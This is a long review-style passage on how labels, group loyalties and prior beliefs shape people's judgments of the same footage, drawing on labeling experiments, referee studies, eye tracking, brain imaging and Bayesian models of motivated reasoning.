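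Half of the students who received information about Hannah's background saw a tape that began with her in a tree-lined park, in a suburb of five- and six-bedroom houses. A fact sheet said her father was an attorney and her mother a freelance writer. The other half saw her in a bare, fenced schoolyard in a district of run-down two-family homes, and read that her parents were a meat packer and a seamstress. Some students in each group rated her straight away. The rest first watched the same 12-minute film of her answering 25 test problems. The researchers had scripted an inconsistent performance, in which she got some easy and some difficult problems right and others wrong, and was attentive at some moments and distracted at others.

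Students who saw only Hannah's surroundings mostly placed her close to her actual grade, and her background made a reliable difference to their ratings in just one of three subject areas. Among students who also saw the test, her background made a reliable difference in all three. Those who thought she was well off rated her above her grade level, and those who thought she was poor rated her below it.

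They also gave different accounts of the test. Students who thought Hannah was well off estimated that she had answered 94% of the easy problems and 69% of the moderate ones correctly, while the others estimated 79% and 53%. The two estimates for the difficult problems were almost the same (37% and 36%). The first group also thought the test was harder, which would excuse her mistakes. They placed it at a grade level of 4.8, while the others placed it at 3.9.

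The number of problems Hannah got right is a fact about the film, so expectations clearly affected answers to a factual question. It is less clear whether they affected what students noticed. Few people could keep count of 25 answers in three categories of difficulty, and a student who had lost track could have estimated the number from a general impression that Hannah was bright. Darley and Gross do not give her true score, so we can't tell from the estimates which group was closer to it.

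Darley and Gross explain the results in two steps. First, people who know only a child's background treat it as a hypothesis about her ability, because they think it unfair or unsound to judge her on that alone. Then, when they watch her take a test, they look for evidence that fits the hypothesis, give it more weight, explain away the rest, and believe that the test convinced them. Students who had watched the test rated their knowledge of Hannah's social class as no more useful than other students did, and all groups placed its usefulness slightly below the middle of the scale. Those who had watched the test were also more willing to judge her. When rating 20 traits and skills, they chose "insufficient information" 22% of the time, compared with 43% for students who had not seen it.

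Children from richer homes do better at school on average, so a sceptic could argue that students were entitled to let Hannah's background guide them when the test was ambiguous. Darley and Gross answer that students who had seen no test did not use her background in that way. But those students may have made the same inference and been reluctant to write it down. The researchers had promised anonymity and left the room, yet they accept that awareness of possible scrutiny could have held people back. If so, the test may have given students an acceptable reason to state a belief they already had. The ratings of Hannah's character give this reading some support. Students who thought she was well off rated her higher on motivation, sociability, maturity and cognitive skill, whether or not they had seen the test. Only ratings of her work habits showed the two-step pattern.

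Viewers have to learn what a label implies before it can affect them. Bromfield, Weisz and Messer showed third, sixth and ninth graders a video of a child failing at a puzzle, and told half of them that the child had an intellectual disability. All the pupils had the same information about the child's achievement scores and ability at puzzles. The label had little effect on the third graders and strong effects on the older pupils, which suggests that it works through viewers' ideas about what such a child is like.

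### Counting behaviour as it happens

Viewers who record what they see while they watch are less likely to be guessing from memory. Allday, Duhon and colleagues (2011), in *The Biasing Effects of Labels on Direct Observation by Preservice Teachers*, trained 122 undergraduates taking a special education course to record whether a pupil was on task at ten-second intervals. Their written definition counted a pupil as off task if he was not looking at the teacher or the task when he should have been. The students practised on three videos, and the researchers kept data only from the 106 who reached at least 75% agreement with expert coding on the last one.

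All participants watched the same three-minute video of a boy in class. One group was given no diagnosis for him, while the others were told that he had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), that he had oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis for persistently hostile and disobedient children, or that he was gifted.

| What the observers learned about the boy | Average number of off-task intervals, out of 18 |
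|---|---|
| Oppositional defiant disorder | 14.0 |
| ADHD | 13.3 |
| Nothing | 12.9 |
| Gifted and talented | 12.2 |

The top and bottom rows differ by nearly two intervals, about a tenth of the video. Any real effect of the label must have arisen within seconds of the behaviour, when observers decided, for example, whether a glance at the desk counted as eye contact with the task.

The evidence for such an effect is weaker than Allday and colleagues suggest. They report that labels affected the counts with a p-value of .01, which means that differences this large would arise about once in a hundred experiments if labels had no effect. Their analysis also took the observers' gender into account. A simpler comparison, using only the published averages and spreads of the four groups, gives a p-value nearer .1. Each group also watched in a separate session, so a noisy room or a different mood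 in one session would look like an effect of the label.

To study how information about a crime affects viewers' judgments, psychologists in Bari and Milan showed 300 people a 45-second clip from a bus camera. In it, a man pushes and punches another, who falls out of the door and hits his head on the pavement. Every participant then rated the attacker's responsibility for hitting, for harming and for killing the victim. The word "kill" brought milder ratings, although the researchers had expected it to bring the harshest. On a scale from 0 to 10, criminal intent averaged 7.0 for hitting, 6.7 for harming and 5.4 for killing.

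The same people answered all three versions and heard the words only after watching, so this was not a label experiment in the usual sense. The words also changed the question. Someone who throws a punch plainly intends to hit but may not intend to kill, so an unbiased viewer would give the same pattern of answers. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether background information changes how people interpret footage.

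### Therapists, teachers and referees

In 1974, Ellen Langer and Robert Abelson tested whether clinical training and experience protect viewers from the influence of labels. They showed clinicians a videotaped interview of a man who had recently applied for a new job, telling half of them that he was a job applicant and the other half that he was a patient. Some of the clinicians were behaviour therapists, who concentrate on what clients do, and others were psychoanalytic therapists, who look for hidden conflicts behind what clients do.

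The behaviour therapists described the man as fairly well adjusted under either label, but the psychoanalytic therapists described him as significantly more disturbed when they thought he was a patient. Throckmorton's *Reparative therapy and confirmation bias* (2012) reproduces some of the descriptions. Psychoanalytic therapists who believed he was a job applicant called him "candid and innovative" or "ordinary, straightforward". Those who believed he was a patient called him a "tight, defensive person" or "frightened of his own aggressive impulses". One found considerable hostility that was "repressed or channeled", so the man need not have shown any in the video.

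Behavioural training may have protected clinicians from the label's influence, or the other group's training may have made them more susceptible to it by teaching them to look beneath ordinary behaviour. But therapists choose their school, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. The behaviour therapists were also not necessarily more accurate. If a man has sought treatment, that is some evidence that he has a problem, and a clinician who ignores it may miss something.

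A later experiment tried to separate the effect of a diagnostic label from the effect of the information it carries. Clinicians rated a woman's problems and prognosis more negatively when told she had once been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder than when they read a description of the corresponding behaviour. The label itself seems to have made their ratings more negative, though they might reasonably have assumed that a colleague who made the diagnosis had seen a severe case.

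In a 1980 experiment that Allday and colleagues summarise, Foster, Algozzine and Ysseldyke showed practising and trainee teachers the same video of a pupil, whom they described as either normal or emotionally disturbed. The label affected both groups, and practising teachers rated the "disturbed" pupil more negatively than trainees did.

Football referees are especially useful to test because they regularly decide whether a tackle was a foul and then, separately, whether it deserves a yellow or red card. Jones, Paull and Erskine (2002) showed 38 referees the same 50 clips, all involving a team in blue. They told half the referees, chosen at random, that the blue team had a reputation for foul and aggressive play. According to *Do Aggressive Reputations Matter in Sport* (2018), an article by the sport psychology company Sporting Bounce, the team was Boca Juniors, and the researchers had picked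 clips from the Argentine league so that referees would know little about the players.

The two groups made about the same number of decisions against the blue team, but referees who had heard about its reputation showed it about 50% more cards. Before the experiment, five experienced referees had sorted the incidents into certain fouls, disputed fouls and harmless challenges, and the extra cards appeared among the certain fouls. Sporting Bounce suggests that referees use a reputation to fill in what they can't make out when two players collide at speed, which doesn't fit this result very well. The reputation seems instead to have made obvious fouls look worse, perhaps by making a late tackle look deliberate. Referees may also show few cards for disputed fouls whatever they know about the team, which would make an effect harder to detect there.

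The experiment had no untrained viewers for comparison, so it shows that training didn't make referees immune to the effect, but not whether training reduced it. *The impact of uniform color on judging tackles in association football* included viewers with different levels of expertise, but it changed the footage. The researchers digitally recoloured one team's shirts blue, green, red or yellow in 52 videos and asked referees and other viewers how rough each tackle was. They found no effect across the four colours. When they compared only red and blue, colour seemed to affect how referees and others who knew the rules well judged tackles from behind. This result could easily be chance because it appeared only after the researchers narrowed the comparison, but it gives no sign that expertise makes viewers less susceptible.

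Some evidence on legal training is more encouraging. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public to solve problems in interpreting statutes. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' did not. However, the judges were reading legal texts, as they are trained to do, and they might be no better than anyone else at describing a crowd on film.

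### Facts compared with verdicts

In the surveys of police footage, viewers disagreed more about verdicts than about facts. The referee experiment, which assigned the label at random, found the same pattern. The reputation label changed the punishments referees gave but had no detectable effect on the number of fouls they called. With about 19 referees in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on foul decisions.

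The other experiments don't allow such a clean comparison. Langer and Abelson asked clinicians how disturbed a man was, which is entirely a matter of interpretation, and Allday and colleagues asked only for a count. In the protest experiment, answers about blocking and screaming shifted along with the verdicts, perhaps because the jurors' instructions tied those facts so closely to the outcome. A juror who reports that protesters blocked a door has nearly decided the case, whereas a referee can call a foul without showing a card.

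Darley and Gross asked both kinds of question about the same film, and the label had large effects on the factual answers. The gaps in the estimates for easy and moderate problems were 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individuals in a group typically differ. Those estimates depended on memory, whereas Allday's observers recorded behaviour as it happened. Their records differed by about 0.7 standard deviations between the two most extreme labels, but by less than half a standard deviation between either of those labels and no label.

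Labels can therefore change what viewers say happened, even when the viewers have no side to defend. But in these experiments, such effects appeared only on questions that required some judgment or guesswork. None of the experiments shows people denying something plainly visible, such as a red shirt or a closed door, because of what they had heard beforehand.

### How much depends on a few small samples

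The main results come from single, small experiments. The protest study had perhaps 25 people for each combination of values and label. Darley and Gross had 15 students in each of their four main groups, the referee study had about 19 in each of two, and Allday and colleagues had between 24 and 27 in each of four. With 15 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects of experiments this small will look large even when the real effects are modest.

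These experiments support one another only loosely, because they used different labels, films and questions, and none closely repeated another's procedure. All except the Italian one date from before preregistration became common in psychology. Preregistering means stating the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out the one comparison that worked. There seems to be no preregistered replication of Darley and Gross's experiment or of Langer and Abelson's. Baron, Albright and Malloy reported in 1995 that they could not reproduce Darley and Gross's central finding about Hannah, so that experiment in particular is weak evidence on its own.

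Clinical trials provide broader evidence that knowing a label can bias trained observers. In some trials, one assessor knows which treatment a patient received and another does not. Researchers who pooled such trials found that, on outcomes requiring judgment, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Misclassifying about 3% of patients was typically enough to produce this bias, so assessors can agree about nearly every patient and still reach noticeably different overall results. The assessors who knew the treatment often had reason to hope it worked, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of hope from that of expectation.

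The protest experiment would be the most informative to repeat, because it is the only one of these that compared viewers with opposing loyalties under the same pair of labels. To measure the shift in each of its four groups to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 185 viewers for each combination of group and label, or nearly 1,500 in all.

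## Eye tracking and brain imaging of people watching the same clip

Questionnaires record only what viewers report after a clip, so psychologists have used two instruments to collect data while people are still watching. An eye tracker records where on the screen a viewer is looking from moment to moment. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood flow, which follow brain activity by a few seconds, and so shows which parts of the brain respond as the clip plays.

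### Viewers who kept their eyes on the officer

Kahan and colleagues found that groups disagreed about the tape in *Scott v. Harris*, but they did not record how anyone watched it. The psychologist Yael Granot told Yale Daily News, in *Video evidence not immune from bias* (2014), that the Kahan survey had inspired her team to study how people view such evidence. Granot, Balcetis and colleagues reported three experiments in *Justice is not blind* (2014).

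In the first study, 152 students and community members at New York University reported how strongly they identified with police officers. They then watched a silent 45-second video of a real altercation between an officer and a civilian, which earlier viewers had rated as ambiguous about whether the officer did wrong. An eye tracker recorded their gaze without their knowledge. Afterwards they said how incriminating the officer's actions were and how severely he should be punished.

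Identification with the police made a difference to the punishment viewers wanted only among those who looked at the officer a lot. According to Pacific Standard's *Let’s Watch the Video—and Confirm Our Prejudices*, frequent lookers who did not identify strongly with the police wanted a harsher punishment, and those who did wanted a lighter one. Viewers whose gaze wandered around the screen did not split this way. The New Republic's *Study: Violent Crime Police Videos May Increase Viewer Bias* adds that looking at the officer more was not linked overall to punishing him more, but the two were linked among viewers who did not identify with the police.

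Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of identification depends on gaze. Some invented numbers show how it works.

| Recommended punishment, from 1 to 7 (illustrative numbers, not data) | Rarely looked at the officer | Often looked at the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak identification with police | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Strong identification with police | 3.4 | 3.0 |

In this example, a researcher who recorded only gaze would see the average rise from 3.4 to 3.7 and might dismiss the increase as chance. A researcher who recorded only identification would find a 0.7-point gap between the rows but would not learn that it came entirely from the people in the right-hand column.

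The disagreement was concentrated among people who had all spent their time looking at the officer. That is hard to explain if viewers disagree mainly because they look at different things, since people who looked at the same thing should then agree more. Much of the disagreement probably arose after their eyes had landed on him. But a count of looks at the officer doesn't show whether a viewer was watching his hands or his face, or which seconds of the struggle she saw.

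Viewers in the first experiment chose where to look. Anger at the police may make someone stare at an officer, so the staring could reflect strong feelings that the questionnaire had measured badly. In the second experiment, 139 people watched a different police video, and the researchers randomly assigned them to focus on either the officer or the civilian. Identification with the police again polarised punishment decisions only among those who paid more attention to the officer. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute this result to differences between people who tend to watch officers and people who don't, and suggests that attention itself amplified the effect of the attitude.

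People who dislike the police may also have learned different things about them, however, and telling viewers where to look does not remove that difference. The third experiment replaced the police with teams that had no history. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a team and showed them a staged fight, which they said had really happened in the laboratory. Team membership affected punishment, but again only among people who looked often at the member of the other team. These viewers had no past encounters with either team, although they may still have expected their own side to behave better.

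Emily Balcetis, who led the research, concluded that "the more you look, the more you find evidence that confirms your assumptions". Her conclusion goes a little beyond the results. According to The New Republic, it holds for viewers who did not identify with the police, but looking more made no reliable difference to those who did. Watching the officer more closely also doesn't mean watching the whole video more closely, because it leaves less time to watch the civilian, whose behaviour might make the officer's actions look more or less justified.

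The samples are also small for a finding of this type. If researchers split 152 viewers evenly into the four groups in the table, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if the gap between weak and strong identifiers were about 0.9 standard deviations larger among frequent lookers than among rare ones. Analyses that use the full range of both measures are somewhat more sensitive, but would still miss a modest interaction more than half the time. The best reason to believe the pattern is that it appeared three times, with different footage. The main outcome was punishment, an evaluative item, so the experiments provide less evidence about whether frequent lookers also disagreed on visible facts.

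### Watching the tape again

Rewatching a video will do little to settle a disagreement about it if viewers' eyes follow the same path across the screen as before. A viewer who missed the officer's hand the first time will miss it again, and may become more confident because she has now "checked". Researchers in Balcetis's group call this possibility visual confirmation bias.

In *Mapping Gaze Trajectory & Visual Confirmation Bias in Legal Decision-Making*, Qu-Lee (2019) proposed a way to compare gaze paths. All participants watched a scripted, ambiguous altercation twice while a hidden tracker recorded their eye movements. The plan was to label each region of the picture, list which region each person was looking at in every frame, and compare the two lists. Qu-Lee's slides give the study's aims but no results.

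Movement and faces draw almost everyone's eyes at the same moments, so even two strangers' gaze paths would match to some extent. A close match between one person's two viewings would be evidence of a personal habit only if the second viewing resembled that person's first more than it resembled other people's. To call the habit a bias, researchers would also have to show that the gaze path depends on what the viewer thought of the police beforehand.

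In *Eyes on Crime*, Qu-Lee, Granot and colleagues (2019) used a community sample of 152 to examine three factors that might draw people's eyes to the officer: how far they identify with the police, how predictable they think the police are, and how malevolent they think the police are. Separating these factors is useful because a person may watch an officer out of dislike or because she can't tell what he will do next. In *The Relationship between Attentional Staring and Video Evidence Interpretation*, Qu-Lee and Balcetis (2023) looked at individual differences in how people direct their attention. In *Seen of the Crime*, Granot and Balcetis (2020) treated viewing instructions as a possible remedy.

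### Partisans in the scanner

If viewers with opposing attitudes diverge after looking, brain activity might show at what stage of processing they do so. For *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content*, Leong, Chen and colleagues scanned 38 people from the Stanford area while they watched 24 videos about immigration policy. The videos were news clips, campaign advertisements and speeches, each one or two minutes long. Participants had already said how much they supported six policies, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and the researchers used these answers to split the sample at its midpoint into liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning halves.

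For each small block of brain tissue, the researchers measured how activity rose and fell over the 35 minutes of video. They then calculated how closely each person's activity matched the average of the others in the same half and the average of the opposite half. Where people match their own half more closely, the two halves are responding differently to the same video. Leong and colleagues call this neural polarization.

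The researchers reasoned that if attitudes changed what viewers attended to, the sides should already differ in the primary visual and auditory cortex, the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes and ears. If attitudes changed only the interpretation, the difference should appear in later areas. In the primary sensory areas, everyone's activity was very similar, and it was no closer to that of their own side than to that of the other. The sides diverged only in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead near the midline. In an earlier experiment, activity there had diverged between people who heard the same ambiguous story after being given different interpretations of it.

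The researchers cut the videos into 86 segments and found that the two sides' activity in this area differed more during segments with more words about risk, such as "threat" and "security", and with more words that are both moral and emotional, such as "violate". People whose activity was closer to one side's average were more likely to say that a video had moved them towards that side's position.

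Leong and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the two sides constructed different accounts of the same events. That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex is also active when people retrieve memories, form impressions of others or think about what others are thinking, so activity there doesn't identify what a viewer was doing. A difference in the sensory areas could have been too small to detect with 38 people. When the researchers tested whether people with closer attitude scores had more similar brain activity, instead of splitting the sample into two halves, they found no reliable relationship anywhere in the brain.

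In *Deeper Than You Think*, Katabi, Simon and colleagues (2023) scanned 34 left-wing and right-wing participants in Israel as they watched campaign advertisements and speeches just before an election. The two sides' brain responses again diverged in later areas, but this time they also diverged in the primary visual and auditory cortex, and the researchers could predict a person's politics from the responses in these early areas alone. Neutral material produced no such differences. In Tel Aviv University's *Do You Have a Rightist or a Leftist Brain?*, Yaara Yeshurun, who heads the laboratory, went so far as to say that the two camps "literally" do not see and hear the same things.

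Differences between the participants may explain part of the conflict. The Israelis were politically involved people in the last days of a campaign, while the Stanford pool leaned liberal, so the views of its "conservative-leaning" half may not have been very different from those of the other half. Even if the Israeli result is correct, the word "literally" needs qualification. Activity in the primary visual cortex depends on which part of the picture falls on which part of the retina. If one group looks at a politician's face and the other at the flag behind him, their visual cortex will respond differently even though their vision works the same way. People can't direct their ears as they do their eyes, but they can stop listening to a speaker they despise.

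The sides can also diverge without pictures. Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations*, played 40 Finns spoken statements for and against immigration. Most participants were fairly supportive of immigration, so the comparison was between more and less supportive people rather than between supporters and opponents. Their brain responses still diverged in frontal areas and in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movement. For the anti-immigration statements, they also diverged in the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. The researchers take this as support for the view that politics affects lower-level processing. However, it is unclear how touch relates to a statement about immigration, and no single area's divergence was reliably linked to people's stated attitudes.

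Other studies mostly point to later stages. Jacoby et al. (2024) found that American partisans watching the same messages diverged in brain areas involved in emotion and political reasoning when the messages were about policy. When the messages attacked a group, the differences appeared in areas involved in emotion and in working out what other people think. No single region was responsible (Annenberg School for Communication, *A New Study Shows How the Brain Processes Partisan Information*). In *An ERP-study on the extent to which partisanship conditions the early processing*, Couto de Jesus, Homan and colleagues (2025) showed people the faces of political leaders and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes, which track it far more quickly than a scanner can. The earliest responses did not seem to depend on party (Dolan, 2025, *Early brain responses to political leaders’ faces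 appear unaffected by partisanship*). A still photograph of a familiar face leaves little to interpret, so this result tells us only a little about video.

All of these studies compare different people, who differ in more than politics. For *Neural Correlates of Political Identity Change*, Boiman, Ohad and colleagues from Yeshurun's laboratory instead scanned the same 21 Israelis twice. The participants watched the same political videos in 2019 and again in 2021, after repeated elections and unexpected alliances had shifted many loyalties. According to Petrova (2026), in *Evolving political views linked to changes in brain activity*, activity changed least in visual and auditory areas and most in areas involved in emotion, memory and reward. The changes were linked to shifts in people's feelings about politicians and parties, but not reliably to shifts in their views on policy.

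Of the scanner studies, this one comes closest to changing a person's attitude and replaying the same clip. Its result seems to conflict with the earlier Israeli one, but they could both be right if the sides' sensory responses reflect stable viewing habits that do not shift with every change in attitude. With 21 people, the difference between a reliable link in one case and an unreliable link in the other may be due to chance. The politicians had also done new things in the meantime, so a viewer who trusted a speaker less after a broken promise, for example, would have had new information as well as a new attitude.

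Nearly all this material was made to persuade. Unlike footage of a car and an officer, a campaign advertisement has a message that viewers can accept or reject, so differences in their brain activity may reflect agreement and disagreement with it. These scanner studies did not show partisans a disputed event and ask them what had happened.

### Seeing, or something that happens next to seeing

Firestone and Scholl see no good evidence that attitudes change visual processing, so they would not be surprised that activity in later areas of the brain differs between viewers with opposing attitudes. They argue partly from illusions. Two grey rectangles of identical brightness can look different because of their surroundings, even to someone who knows they are the same. If even certain knowledge can't change what a person sees, it would be odd if a preference for a political party could.

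Firestone and Scholl mostly argue that published results have other explanations. Some supposed effects on vision are effects on memory. Gantman and Van Bavel reported that people were better at recognising briefly flashed words when the words had to do with morality, as if such words were easier to see. Firestone and Scholl found a similar advantage for words about clothing and for words about transport. The advantage comes from the words being related, not from morality. Related words bring one another to mind, so a reader who has just seen several can identify the next from a glimpse.

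Other effects come from the images themselves. Levin and Banaji had found that Black faces look darker than white faces of the same average brightness, and attributed this to what viewers know about race. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until many viewers could no longer tell the faces' race. Those viewers still saw a difference in brightness, so it must have come from how light and dark were distributed in the images.

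Attention is the explanation that matters most for video. Firestone and Scholl treat a shift of attention much like a turn of the head, which changes only the input to vision. On this view Granot and colleagues' experiments are no evidence that identification alters vision, and they don't need to be. (Balcetis had earlier argued, with David Dunning, that people see an object as closer when they want it, which is among the claims that Firestone and Scholl dispute. The eye-tracking results don't depend on it.)

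Critics replied in commentaries published with the article. One objection is that attention is not like turning the head, because people can attend to something without moving their eyes, and attending to a faint pattern can make it look sharper or higher in contrast. If so, attention works inside visual processing, and anything that steers it, including dislike of the police, can change what a viewer experiences. This objection has some force, but it mostly narrows the disagreement. Both sides accept that what people care about affects what they attend to, which in turn affects what they see. They differ over whether to call that an effect of attitudes on perception.

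Another reply comes from predictive theories of the brain, which hold that vision always combines signals from the eyes with expectations about what is likely to be there, so no stage of seeing is free of prior belief. Supporters point to the many nerve pathways that run from higher areas of the brain back to visual ones. Firestone and Scholl accept that these pathways exist but think they prove little, because most brain areas have several functions. The visual cortex is also active when people imagine or recall a scene, so a signal that reaches it from a higher area need not change what they see. The same caution applies to the Israeli scans, since a viewer who remembers last week's rally during a campaign advertisement is also using his visual cortex.

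### A hand that disappears

Researchers can test one claim of the predictive theories with moving images. Hudson and colleagues (2018) showed people a hand that reached for an object and vanished on the way, then asked them to indicate where they had last seen it. McDonough and Bach (2023), in *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, repeated the experiment online with 150 people and analysed data from 133 of them.

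Each clip showed an arm reaching across a table towards an object such as an apple or a stapler. The hand moved either in a straight line or in an arch. In half the clips the path made sense, because the hand arched over an obstacle or moved straight with nothing in its way. In the other half, the researchers had digitally added or removed the obstacle, so the hand headed straight into a lamp or arched over empty space. The hand disappeared after about half a second or less, and participants clicked where the tip of the index finger had last been.

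Viewers' clicks on the hand's position shifted towards the path a sensible person would have taken. People placed a straight-moving hand about 2.5 pixels higher when there was an obstacle ahead than when there was none, as if the hand had begun to rise. They placed an arching hand about 4.9 pixels lower when there was no obstacle to clear. Both shifts are around a millimetre on an ordinary desktop monitor. They appeared even among people whose only task was to watch, and were largest among those who had to decide beforehand which path the hand should take.

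McDonough and Bach's evidence is better than most of what Firestone and Scholl criticise. They registered in advance which data they would exclude, and the journal accepted the article before its reviewers knew the results, though the accepted version was formally registered after the analysis. Participants responded with a location on a screen, which depends less on word choice than an answer about whether protesters "blocked" a door.

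The study does not rule out every alternative explanation. Participants clicked after the hand had disappeared, so they were reporting a memory, though a very recent one. In both comparisons they clicked higher when there was an obstacle, which stayed on the screen while they clicked. A tall object in the middle of the scene might simply draw clicks upward. However, McDonough and Bach cite related experiments that found similar shifts when the expectation came from what an actor said he was about to do, or from what participants had imagined.

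McDonough and Bach leave open where the expectation comes from. Viewers may be thinking about what the person wants, or their visual systems may have learned from a lifetime of watching arms that hands go around obstacles. In the second case, the effect would be built into vision, as it is with the grey rectangles, and would be consistent with Firestone and Scholl's position. The larger shift among people who predicted the path supports the first explanation, and the smaller shift among people with no task supports the second. McDonough and Bach think both contribute.

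### What it means to say that viewers "see" differently

Someone who says "I saw the car hit him" may mean that they were looking at the bumper, that they visually experienced the contact, that they interpreted a lurch of the car as an impact, or that they now remember an impact. The evidence is stronger for some of these meanings than for others. Viewers who looked at the same person still judged him differently according to their loyalties, and in brain scans, partisans' activity differs more consistently in areas that deal with meaning and emotion than in areas that deal with light and sound. Opposed viewers can therefore fairly be said to see an arrest *as* different things, in the everyday sense of interpreting it differently.

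Research has not shown that loyalty changes what viewers visually experience when they watch footage of a disputed event. The best evidence for any such effect is a shift of about a millimetre in where people located a hand. Their expectations about how hands move produced the shift, and they had no reason to care where the hand went. A millimetre on a screen would not make viewers see a collision on an empty road, but it could matter when a bumper passes very close to a man's legs and the question is whether it touched him. To test whether loyalty can cause a similar shift, researchers would have to show opposed viewers the same near miss, stop the clip, and ask them to mark where the bumper was.

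## Whether the cause is motive, prior belief or loyal answering

If viewers on opposing sides marked the car's bumper in different places, it might be because they wanted the car to hit or miss the agent, because they expected one or the other before the clip began, or because they moved the mark to help their side. Few video studies can separate these causes. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem using news reports, quiz questions and ballot measures, and some of their methods could work with footage.

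### Two viewers who both reason correctly

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1:1, and 5% is the same as 1:19. The rule is then one multiplication:

*odds after watching = odds before watching × likelihood ratio*

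The likelihood ratio is the probability of the footage if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If an ambiguous clip of an arrest has a ratio of 3 in favour of misconduct, an arrest involving misconduct is three times as likely as a proper one to produce footage like this.

Ann trusts the police, and before watching the clip she thinks there is a 5% chance of misconduct. The clip triples her odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. Beth starts at 50%, and the clip triples her odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If a survey asks whether the officer did wrong, Ann will probably say no and Beth yes, although they gave the clip the same weight and neither made a mistake.

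The clip widened the gap between Ann and Beth from 45 to 61 percentage points, but Beth's odds stayed at 19 times Ann's because the rule multiplied both by 3. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into an addition. Both women's log-odds rise by log 3 (about 1.1), so the gap between them stays at log 19 (about 2.9). A growing gap in percentage points therefore doesn't prove bias. Much stronger evidence would nearly close that gap. A clip with a ratio of 1,000, for example, would take Ann to 98% and Beth to 99.9%. Watching the ambiguous clip again would not close the gap unless they noticed something new.

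### When a wish changes the weight of the evidence

In motivated reasoning, the likelihood ratio a viewer uses depends on what she would like to be true. Kahan, in the Cultural Cognition Project's *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, defines the politically motivated kind by comparison with a simple Bayesian model. The economist Michael Thaler does something similar. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a term to the rule:

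*log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive*

Here the motive is how much more a person wants to believe the claim than to reject it, and φ is how strongly such wishes influence her. If φ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule. Suppose Beth's dislike of the police doubles the ratio she uses and Ann's loyalty halves hers.

| | Before the clip | After, if both use a ratio of 3 | After, if wishes change the ratio |
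|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability of misconduct | 5% | 14% | 7% (ratio of 1.5) |
| Beth's probability of misconduct | 50% | 75% | 86% (ratio of 6) |
| Beth's odds divided by Ann's | 19 | 19 | 76 |

Now the same clip has moved Ann and Beth apart on the log-odds scale too. Wishes don't always have this effect. If the man on the ground were Ann's brother, she might trust the police and still hope to find misconduct, and that hope would move her closer to Beth's view.

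A wider gap in log-odds suggests motive, but honest viewers can produce one too. Beth may use a ratio of 6 because she is a nurse and knows what that hold does to a person's breathing. Viewers may also have different explanations in mind. When the man jerks his arm, one viewer may think he is resisting and another that he is in pain. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes a Bayesian who gives each competing explanation a weight, works out what the evidence implies under each, and averages the results. A wish can distort the weights, but so can ordinary differences in experience.

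Another possible cause is the difficulty of changing one's mind. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model a person who weighs the usefulness of a belief against the effort and risks of adopting it, such as losing friends. In their simulations, agents given the same evidence become polarised. The simulations show that such effort and risks could have this effect, but do not measure how large they are for real people.

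### Why the answers can look identical

Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, has studied whether data can separate motives from prior beliefs at all, notably in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain the difficulty in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. Someone who believes a claim because they want it to be true responds to new information much like someone who believes it because of earlier evidence.

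A third hypothetical viewer, Cora, has had experience of the police that would justify the same 5% as Ann's, but her resentment of them has already raised her starting point to 50%. The ambiguous clip takes her to 75%, like Beth, and any further clip will move both by the same amount. No one could tell from their responses to any sequence of videos that Beth's starting point came from experience and Cora's from resentment. Little and Nunnari accept that almost no design could detect a motive that affects only the starting point. They also think such a motive does less harm in the long run, because people who treat new evidence alike will eventually agree if they get enough of it.

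Motives that distort the evidence itself are easier to detect in principle, but a single answer after a clip is not enough to detect them. If Beth ends at 86%, she may have started at 50% and doubled the proper likelihood ratio of 3, or started at 67% and used the proper ratio. *Bayesian or biased?* criticises earlier experiments on political reasoning for measuring people's worldviews and identities but neglecting their more specific prior beliefs. Much of the video research, including the *Scott* study, has the same weakness.

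Asking viewers for a probability before and after the clip would help, but would not be enough to establish bias. A move from 50% to 86% is biased only if the correct likelihood ratio is below about 6, and nobody knows that ratio for a real arrest video. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, found a similar equivalence in a model of elections, where they could translate voters with motives into fully Bayesian voters with different preferences or information.

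A test therefore needs something more to separate motive from prior belief. Researchers can invent evidence whose likelihood ratio they know, though this makes the evidence less realistic. They can also change people's motives at random, though a new loyalty may bring new expectations. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now consider this random assignment necessary. Or researchers can check whether people's reasoning violates a property that Bayesian reasoning has at any likelihood ratio.

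### Evidence that should change nobody's mind

Thaler's experiment uses messages with a likelihood ratio of 1, so a Bayesian should not change their beliefs in response. In June 2018, about 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions online. For one question, they learned that the US had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and estimated the figure for 2016. They had to give a guess that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low.

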